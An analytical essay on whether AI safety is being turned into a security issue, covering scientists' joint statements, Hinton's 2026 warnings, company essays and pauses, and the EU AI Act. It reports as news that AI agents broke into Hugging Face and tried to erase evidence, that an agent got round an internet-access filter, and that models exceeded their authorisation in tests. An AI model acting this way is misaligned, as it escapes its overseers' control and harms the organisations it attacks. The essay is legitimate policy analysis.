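A smaller group of scientists has made much more specific requests through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements. Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. The participants asked governments to require the registration of AI models above a certain level of capability, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

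In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power in unauthorised ways, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its creators about its behaviour. In Venice that September, the participants asked states to create authorities that could detect and respond to AI emergencies, with an international body to coordinate them. They also called for developers to show that powerful systems are safe before deploying them, and for independent research into ways to verify such claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants repeated the call for safety assurances and for red lines that states could verify.

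These statements come closer to a full securitising move, because they name both a catastrophe for humanity and the measures that might prevent it. They also address the worry that global threats tend to become national ones. An American official can hardly dismiss them as a Chinese attempt to slow the United States when leading American researchers have signed, and the same applies to Chinese officials when leading Chinese researchers have signed. At the Beijing meeting, participants recalled that scientists on both sides of the Cold War had helped avert nuclear catastrophe.

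But no treaty has followed. The list called on legislatures, companies and rival governments, so none of them could have adopted all of it alone. A joint statement gives each of them a reason to act, but it can't force any of them to act before the others.

### Two warnings in September 2026

On 16 September 2026 Hinton took his warning to American legislators at a closed briefing in the Capitol, hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) also lists Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra as invited speakers. Cotra had investigated a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform of the company Hugging Face and tried to erase the evidence.

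When reporters asked afterwards how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people did something, and he called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl". The 2023 statement had included neither a deadline nor an incident. His requests were still broad. He wanted Congress to put safeguards in place and development to slow down, but in his reported remarks he did not specify a law, an agency or a limit.

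Sanders had invited both parties. Almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and the only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, said afterwards that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control over these agents. Kennedy said that even a one per cent chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously, but he thought Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

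These reactions show that some legislators were willing to talk about AI as a matter of survival, but they are weak evidence of Hinton's influence. The legislators had chosen to attend, and some were probably already worried. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but Semafor had reported his plan for it the week before the briefing.

Twelve days later Hinton and twenty-one other researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. The paper explains to policymakers, "including heads of government", how this could happen. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. A company that automated their work could run many copies of an AI researcher at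 once, and each improvement would make all the copies better at finding the next one.

Whether this process speeds up or runs down depends on the returns to research effort, which the researchers call *r*. If *r* is greater than 1, each gain in research capacity makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows because ideas become harder to find faster than the new researchers can make up for. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the paper's central estimates of *r* as roughly 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. With full automation and similar returns, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The result depends heavily on both assumptions, and the researchers accept that shortages of computer hardware,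 tasks that resist automation or falling returns could prevent the explosion.

Their requests are the most detailed of any in these warnings. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports that they want auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reporting of several indicators:

- the share of research that AI systems carry out
- the pace of progress
- the division of research spending
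- the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions

The researchers also propose specific safety requirements, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the power to stop them. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) reports that they also want governments to prepare emergency plans, including plans for job losses and international conflict. They warn that, in the most extreme case, losing control could lead to human extinction.

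This is a complete securitising move. It has a referent object, a mechanism and measures, and the researchers warn that the "window for action may close", a phrase Olson (2026) used in the headline of his Axios report. A power to halt a private company's experiments, or a cap on its systems' capabilities, would probably count as an extraordinary measure under the three-step test. Compulsory reporting alone probably would not, since governments already require it of banks and drug companies.

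### How a warning about ozone became a treaty

Supporters of this view can cite a case in which scientists who held no government office warned of a global danger and governments acted. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Molina and Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. The gases drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions do not use it up. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

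Industry disputed the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if scientists showed them to be harmful, and maintained for years that scientists had not done so. American consumers bought fewer spray cans anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Other uses kept growing. When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, they agreed to cooperate on research but could not agree on any cuts. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity.

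Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring. No model had predicted such a large loss. NASA's satellite data confirmed it, and maps of the "ozone hole" made it visible to the public. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

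Circumstances helped the scientists a good deal. The harm was a familiar disease, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the loss of ozone without a chemical company's permission. A small number of firms made most of the gases, and the largest expected to be able to sell substitutes. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them but not their foreign competitors, so they had a reason to prefer a treaty. Inside the Reagan administration, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency argued for cuts against opposition from other officials, and White House economists found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave governments a reason to join, and no government thought that giving up CFCs would weaken it in a war.

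By the three-step test, the measures are the most convincing part, because governments that had refused cuts in 1985 accepted them thirty months later. It is less clear that a security claim changed their position. Negotiators spoke mostly about health, costs and timetables, and they gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, which looks more like managing a serious risk than responding to an emergency. Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers respond to threats to humanity, counts ozone as at least a partial success for securitisation on humanity's behalf. The case is strong evidence that scientists can start such a process but weaker evidence that they can complete it, because the result also depended on sympathetic officials and on companies that had alternatives.

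### When experts disagree in public

An audience that relies on experts may not know what to do when the experts contradict each other. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the 2023 statement and has repeatedly dismissed fears of extinction. In a survey that year of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median probability given to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 per cent, though estimates varied widely. Hansen and Nissenbaum suggest that repeated public disputes over environmental evidence led people to see some environmental experts as political actors, whereas computer security experts largely kept their reputation for objectivity. AI scientists now argue in public much as environmental scientists did, so they may lose their own reputation for objectivity.

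One reply is that governments built cyber security agencies even though computer scientists also disagreed about which attacks were likely. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Disagreement over probability matters less, too, when the possible loss is very large. Kennedy reasoned this way about a one per cent chance, and many people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

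This reply works fairly well against the claim that governments must wait for consensus, but less well when the dispute is about remedies. A legislator who accepts a 5 per cent risk still has to choose between a halt, a reporting rule and more research, and experts who agree about the danger disagree about all three. The signatories of 2023 avoided this problem by not proposing any remedy. The twenty-two researchers did better because they got people from rival companies to support a specific list of proposals, but it is much easier to get twenty-two signatures than several hundred.

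### Experts with ties to AI companies

The other serious objection is that the scientists may not be independent of the AI industry. The researchers behind the 2026 paper include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta. Many academics also take research money from AI companies or own shares in them. Warnings about a product's power can advertise it, and costly rules can protect established firms from smaller rivals. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were encouraging fears of extinction partly to obtain rules that would burden open-source competitors.

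Defenders answer that insiders know things outsiders don't, and that company employees have signed warnings their employers did not welcome. InfoCom notes that the employees who joined the 2026 paper did so in a personal capacity, alongside academics such as Bengio and Andrew Barto. Hinton gave up a senior post at Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. A warning is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when DuPont finally accepted that its own product was harmful.

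This answer is stronger for some measures than for others. A licence that only a rich company could afford might benefit OpenAI or Anthropic, so their scientists' support for one would prove little. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would restrict the leading companies most, so their scientists' support for it is more persuasive. Signing in a personal capacity helps less, because the audience still sees the signatory's job title even though the company has committed to nothing.

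Even a fully independent scientist would have to rely largely on the companies themselves for evidence that AI is taking over AI research. Farman's team, by contrast, could measure ozone with its own instruments. According to the 2026 paper, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, and OpenAI said that its systems routinely do tasks that would take its staff days. Hinton can interpret such figures without a salary from either company, but he can't collect them. The auditors and compulsory reports that he and his co-authors want would reduce this dependence, but a government would first have to impose them or the companies would have to agree to them.

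## The view that AI companies have the most influence

Officials and scientists both depend on AI companies to learn what the newest systems can do. On this view, the companies have more influence than either group over whether AI safety becomes a security issue. Some people who hold this view are unhappy that the companies have so much influence. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the public should stop entrusting so much power to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

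The view rests mainly on what companies can do without asking anyone. A company's managers can stop a dangerous training run themselves, while a government first has to find out that the run is taking place. Managers can also refuse to stop one, and in November 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress to let regulators overrule companies like his.

### Several roles at once

AI companies fit awkwardly into securitisation theory because they build the systems that people fear, hold most of the evidence about them, and sometimes warn the public against them. Rita Floyd would call a company that creates a danger the source of the threat, as she does with polluters. But in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* she also gives functional actors their own task of endorsing or vetoing a securitisation on behalf of other people. She uses "veto" to mean open opposition, which may well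 fail, rather than a legal power to block.

Floyd separates this task from several others. An arms manufacturer that tells its government to treat a neighbouring state as a threat is requesting a securitisation, sometimes because it sees a real danger and sometimes to sell weapons. Requesters act before a securitisation begins, while functional actors support or oppose one that is already under way. Executors carry out the measures. She then divides functional actors into five roles:

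- gatekeepers, such as newspapers and social media companies, which control what the public learns
- legitimaters, such as parliaments, which give or withhold approval
- epistemic communities, which contribute expert knowledge
- rebels, who are ordinary people speaking out or protesting
- champions, who lend their fame to a cause

She did not write about AI companies, but her categories cover most of what they do.

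| What the company does | Role |
|---|---|
| Trains a system that could cause great harm | Source of the threat |
| Asks a government to treat AI as a threat to survival | Requester |
| Tells legislators that a safety rule would help China | Functional actor opposing a measure on the nation's behalf |
| Publishes tests of its own systems | Epistemic community |
| Chooses which tests to publish | Gatekeeper |
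| Sends a well-known chief executive to argue for a measure | Champion |
| Stops a training run or admits inspectors | Executor |

A company that opposes a rule because it would cost the company money is speaking for itself. If the company argues that the rule would leave the country exposed to a foreign rival, it is speaking for the nation. Floyd would then count it as a functional actor because its argument is about security, though she accepts that it may mainly want to help itself. A company lobbying against a rule on commercial grounds therefore has good reason to put its objection in terms of national security.

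A company's role also depends on whether a government already treats the issue as a security threat. American officials were already treating Chinese AI as a national security threat when they restricted chip exports in 2022, so a company that supports or opposes measures against China is a functional actor. No government has yet been convinced enough that AI endangers humanity to take emergency measures, so a company that warns of this danger is still a requester, much like the scientists.

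Floyd's scheme leaves out the influence that companies can have without speaking. She says that an arms industry on which a country's exports depend is only a factor in a decision, and becomes an actor when it speaks. But a government that hopes for investment in data centres may be lenient with AI companies even if they say nothing, and a company can withhold a worrying test result. Anyone who judges the companies' influence by their public statements will probably underestimate it.

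### Security arguments against regulation

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examined the responses of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon and found national security arguments in all four.

OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It said state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy, and asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon said open markets and technological dynamism would best serve national security. Anthropic supported the aim of American dominance and asked agencies to remove barriers to deploying AI rapidly.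 It also warned that an energy shortage could force developers to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

The referent object in these responses is the United States, or its lead in AI, and the audience is the officials who were writing the plan. The proposed measures are unusual for a security claim because the companies mostly wanted the state to regulate less, whereas someone who declares an emergency normally wants it to do more. The companies endorsed the national securitisation of Chinese AI and used it to oppose rules on themselves.

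Abiri calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who hold it think an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and regulate later. He argues that this turns a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival, in which leniency looks like the only patriotic option. The argument is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

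According to Abiri, the belief is sound only if three assumptions hold.

**A lead has to last.** He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a popular ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Those figures are old, and a ranking based on users' preferences is a crude measure of strategic advantage. But Amodei, who has an incentive to emphasise the American lead, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

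**Regulation has to slow companies down enough to matter.** Abiri replies that good regulation can save time. He cites the median review time for a new drug in the United States, which fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He adds that Chinese companies are regulated too, and that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This example shows that American companies are not racing against unregulated rivals, but it also weakens his case, because a safety review can take half a year, which may be most of a company's lead.

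Rushing to develop AI first improves security only if being first adds more security than rushing removes. Abiri thinks it would not, because rivals would soon have the same dangerous capabilities and everyone would have fewer safeguards against them.

Abiri makes a good case that companies used security language against regulation, but it is less clear how much difference they made. In January 2025, about two months before the companies responded, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety and announced the goal of American dominance. Google and Anthropic then repeated the administration's phrases to it. The companies seem more likely to have endorsed what officials had already decided than to have made the decision for them.

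The companies also lost at least one important contest. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters of the ban said that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The companies were not united, since Amodei publicly opposed the ban.

### Warnings about their own products

In 2026 some of the same companies made security claims that pointed towards more regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei began the year with a 38-page essay warning that AI would "test who we are as a species". Humanity was the referent object, as in the one-sentence statement that Amodei and his rivals signed in 2023. Unlike the 2023 statement, the warnings that followed in August and September came with proposed measures, some of which the companies took.

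On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. The risk was to computer systems on which people and governments everywhere depend. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. It was addressing governments and customers, but did not need their consent because it could impose these restrictions itself.

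OpenAI built the system, tested it, declared it dangerous, chose the remedy, and started to release it two days later. Few other industries have a comparable case. The quick release makes it hard to see the designation as a claim that survival was at stake, and it was closer to risk-based security. The case also shows how much depends on the company, because an outsider would have found it very difficult to make the same judgement first.

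On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, which would mainly benefit the American public, according to Reuters. Eighteen months earlier, the company had proposed a voluntary partnership. In June it published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism". Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that this would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. The change is striking because OpenAI had previously described state legislation as a threat to national security. Still, a request for safety legislation belongs to ordinary politics unless the company also claims that ordinary politics is too slow. A national law can also suit a company that would rather not deal with separate laws in fifty states.

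Amodei came closer to a full securitising move on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which gave his audience a deadline as well as a recent precedent.

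His plan has three steps, each with a different audience:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, provided that each side could verify it.

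The companies were the quickest to respond. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. But OpenAI could have refused to admit evaluators, so its promise is better evidence of acceptance than Musk's statement.

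Governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had therefore persuaded the audience for his first step, but not the governments that mattered most for the other two.

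On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they described AI as a potential risk to all, which makes humanity the referent object again. The agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments is the part of Amodei's plan that suits this audience. The Security Council can impose obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, and both had just dismissed a slowdown. Addressing the council was a sign of the two executives' standing, but it gave them no power over its members.

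Employees made their own appeal for the measure named in the title of their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their audience included their employers as well as the public. Amodei linked to the letter's website in his essay and also described his goal as "pacing the frontier". In Floyd's scheme, employees are part epistemic community and part rebel, because they know the systems from the inside but have no authority to speak for the company. They can also resign, as Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Alberto thinks his departure helped make safety a mainstream concern.

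The executives kept appealing to national rivalry after they began to speak for humanity. In a paper about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Decoder described an essay that Amodei published in June as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that even alongside his September plan, he supported stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Anthropic is therefore requesting one securitisation on behalf of humanity while supporting another based on national rivalry, and the second gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the first.

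### Whether the companies profit from their warnings

Many critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the AI race, Anthropic was winning it, had just made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an interest in a rule that keeps everyone in place. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire makes much the same charge against Anthropic that Andrew Ng made against large AI companies in 2023, and singles out the company's arguments for export controls. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who thinks that regulation aimed at the largest laboratories would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

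One way to test this suspicion is to look for losses that a company would not have accepted just for publicity. There were several in 2026.

In August OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A week later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

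These decisions must have been expensive, and they are good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that it was acting against its commercial interest. Its agents had already attacked another company, so carrying on as before would have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and the loss of customers. Few businesses would want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions.

Anthropic's decisions are a somewhat better test. In August it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, after its own models had broken into real organisations during tests. In November it went further, with no new incident prompting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law and lists measures that Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November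 to January, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before letting anyone use a new model that advances the frontier in research on its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than a hundred to follow. According to Freedom Bunker, a hostile source, Anthropic also paused new frontier releases, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

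Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race in which the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up part of its lead to a competitor that was not slowing down. But investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh noted in *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut at $83. One morning's trading is a poor guide to how much a delay harms a company, and the shares may have risen for other reasons, but the rise suggests that a reputation for caution can be worth money.

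The voluntary measures are also weaker than the compulsory ones Amodei wants. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic imposed only 14 on itself. A long wait would be ruinous for a company whose rivals don't observe it but bearable if they all do, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than the cynical one that Anthropic will sacrifice little. A sincere executive and a purely commercial one would both behave this way, so the gap is weak evidence about Amodei's motives.

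The content of Amodei's proposals is more informative. The rules would apply only to frontier companies. This answers the complaint that they would crush small firms, but not Le Pogam's worry about a newcomer that grows large enough to compete. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but still thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. He says the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

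It is much more plausible that Anthropic and OpenAI believe their warnings and also prefer remedies they can live with than that the warnings are only marketing. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, finds this inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he and Sanders want to ban superintelligence instead. The bigger problem with company warnings may be that they make moderate remedies look like the most anyone could responsibly ask for.

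### What companies cannot do alone

A company can act quickly on its own systems but has no authority over anyone else's. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns in September, but Zuckerberg still implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Amodei concedes that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

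Companies also control how far outsiders can check their claims. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with privileges similar to employees'. This is a concession, because it lets people whom Anthropic does not pay see some of the evidence. But thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has granted everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that written risk reports would restrain a company that set out to game them. As a warning, he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept another for its own use.

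This dependence on consent gives the companies a great deal of power to block action. They can withhold evidence, keep inspectors out, or tell a government that already fears China what it wants to hear. They have had less success asking governments for something new. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 encouraged internal controls and outside audits, but it was voluntary, so the companies could already have done most of what it encouraged by themselves.

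Even if every AI company wanted to slow down, they would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking competition law, whatever their reasons. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would require government support.

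## The view that AI safety should stay in ordinary politics

People who think AI safety should stay in ordinary politics want governments to handle it without treating AI as a threat to survival. For example, a legislature that wanted rival AI companies to agree on safety limits could amend competition law by an ordinary vote. Supporters of this view may still think the danger is serious. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously, but they want parliaments, workplaces and communities to decide how to govern AI. Supporters object to what governments tend to do once people accept a claim that survival is at stake, whether it came from an official, a scientist or a company.

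### Less security, more politics

Wæver summed up his preference as "less security, more politics!" He had in mind the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, when Western governments tried to persuade Communist ones to stop treating ordinary contact across the border as an attack. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, began by stabilising the existing order in Europe, which left the Eastern regimes with less excuse to suppress contact and dissent. Wæver thinks this policy helped make the revolutions of 1989 possible, though he does not claim that it caused them.

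He applied the same reasoning to the environment, citing Richard Moss, who warned that the powerful central bodies suited to defence against an army usually deal poorly with environmental problems, especially global ones. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, worried that security talk would bring in nationalism, which tends to divide people into "us" and "them". People who look for threats abroad may also overlook their own part in the damage. This last warning fits American AI policy well, since the chip controls left American laboratories largely free to build what they liked.

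Wæver also argues that those in power can call an issue a matter of security and take control of it. He therefore compares challenging a ruling elite to playing against someone who can change the rules at any time. Barry Buzan, his co-author on the 1998 book, preferred to treat the environment as an economic problem, so that producers, consumers and tax authorities would have to count the cost of damage. The equivalent for AI would be to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, through liability law or compulsory insurance.

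Buzan also saw that campaigners want the security label because it signals danger, sets priorities and mobilises people as few other words can. The 1998 book treats desecuritisation as the better option in the long run but accepts that some threats leave a state no choice but to securitise them. Governments have not yet securitised AI safety, so they would only have to avoid doing so, not reverse it.

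### Managing a risk without declaring an emergency

Governments already deal with many serious dangers using neither emergency measures nor quite ordinary politics. Some scholars described this approach as a diluted, permanent form of securitisation, but Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that it has its own logic. People making threat-based claims point to a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy army, while those making risk-based claims point to the conditions that make harm possible and propose long-term precautions to change them.

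The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows the difference. An official who saw the agents as a threat would want to stop them and disable any others like them. An official who saw a risk would ask how the agents got out of their test environment, and would require every developer to build stronger test environments. In ordinary politics, legislators might argue about who should pay for the damage and whether stricter rules would be worth the cost.

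In the Vilnius University doctoral thesis *Fortifying Digital Europe*, Lingevičius (2025) directly compares the threat-based and risk-based approaches. The table also includes ordinary politics, as the Copenhagen School understands it.

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in danger | The survival of a referent object | A referent object that may come to harm later | Interests and values that people rank differently |
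| Source of the danger | A direct cause, often an enemy | Conditions that make harm possible | A problem whose causes and importance people dispute |
| What it demands | Immediate defence | Lasting precaution and monitoring | A decision that enough people will support |
| What it permits | Extraordinary measures | Long-term programmes of standards, assessments and limits | Anything the usual procedures allow, including bans |

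Corry says risk politics has its own dangers as well as advantages. One danger is that it has no obvious end. An army can retreat, but the conditions that make an accident possible may last as long as the technology does, so officials can always justify another inspection or database. Risk politics may still be preferable to emergency rule, because people can debate each precaution and repeal it if it fails.

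A harder problem for this approach is that risk management may depend on the fear its supporters want to avoid. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) found that people often discuss climate change in apocalyptic terms, but that this rarely leads to extraordinary measures. The usual result is more risk management, and they argue that the apocalyptic claims make it legitimate. If AI policy works the same way, warnings of extinction would help make moderate rules legitimate, even if nobody declares an emergency.

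### The European Union's AI Act

The largest test of the risk-based approach is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. Its legislators defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and European officials present the result as a pyramid. Lingevičius studied the EU's strategy documents and interviewed people involved, including a European Commission representative who said that "very, very dangerous stuff" was at the top.

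At that level the Act bans eight practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour and inferring emotions at work or school. The next level covers high-risk uses in eight fields, such as hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure. Developers must meet strict requirements before selling these systems. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be identified as AI. The Act adds no duties for the rest, which the Commission believes are the vast majority.

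Lingevičius finds each part of Corry's model in European policy. The referent objects are fundamental rights, democracy and safety. The conditions that could lead to harm include intrusive or discriminatory systems and, in the longer term, machines that escape human control. The response is a lasting programme of human oversight, assessments and new institutions, which policymakers did not have to break rules or name an enemy to create. By the three-step test this is not securitisation, because the Commission, the European Parliament and national governments negotiated the Act through ordinary politics.

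The pyramid looks more scientific than it is. Lingevičius argues that its levels reflect political compromise and a wish to protect innovation as well as evidence of harm. He also worries that technical assessments can hide disputed choices from the public. Hansen and Nissenbaum found the same problem with experts in cyber security, so avoiding emergency language does not guarantee an open debate. The Act also leaves out military AI, where the consequences of failure could be worst.

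The Act's history is a partial answer to Methmann and Rothe. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the best-known warning about extinction, so fear of extinction was not needed to start the process. But the original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added these duties, and extra ones for the most powerful models, during the negotiations, when warnings about extinction were in the news.

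### Predictions that may fulfil themselves

Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025) that people who expect the state to take over advanced AI may be helping to bring that about. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. This is narrower than the Copenhagen School's meaning, so his argument applies mainly to national securitisation.

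Leicht was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had recently won a defence contract. They proposed that great powers should deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. An earlier essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024), had treated a government takeover of advanced AI as more or less certain. Leicht thinks such predictions influence policy groups, which see influential people preparing for a takeover and rewrite their own proposals to suit one. Money and attention follow, and fewer people ask whether a takeover is a good idea.

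He also suspects the motives of those who make these predictions. Newcomers would struggle to displace an established developer with close ties to the government, and defence contractors would gain customers. Safety advocates might hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product would agree to make a strategic asset safer.

His evidence that a takeover was not yet under way was reasonable for its time. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget. When Donald Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked mostly about its civilian benefits and risks. Four months after the essay, the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a clear increase but still a small share of military spending.

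The evidence for the self-fulfilling part is much weaker. Leicht describes a plausible mechanism and people with reasons to trigger it, but he does not trace any government decision to a prediction. He admits that AI may matter more to national security than he thinks, in which case the forecasters would be right without having caused anything.

He gives five reasons to avoid a takeover:

- Secrecy would weaken expert criticism and democratic oversight.
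- The change would be irreversible.
- Unequal access to AI could lead to conflict between states.
- Government control could damage a successful American industry.
- A military race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

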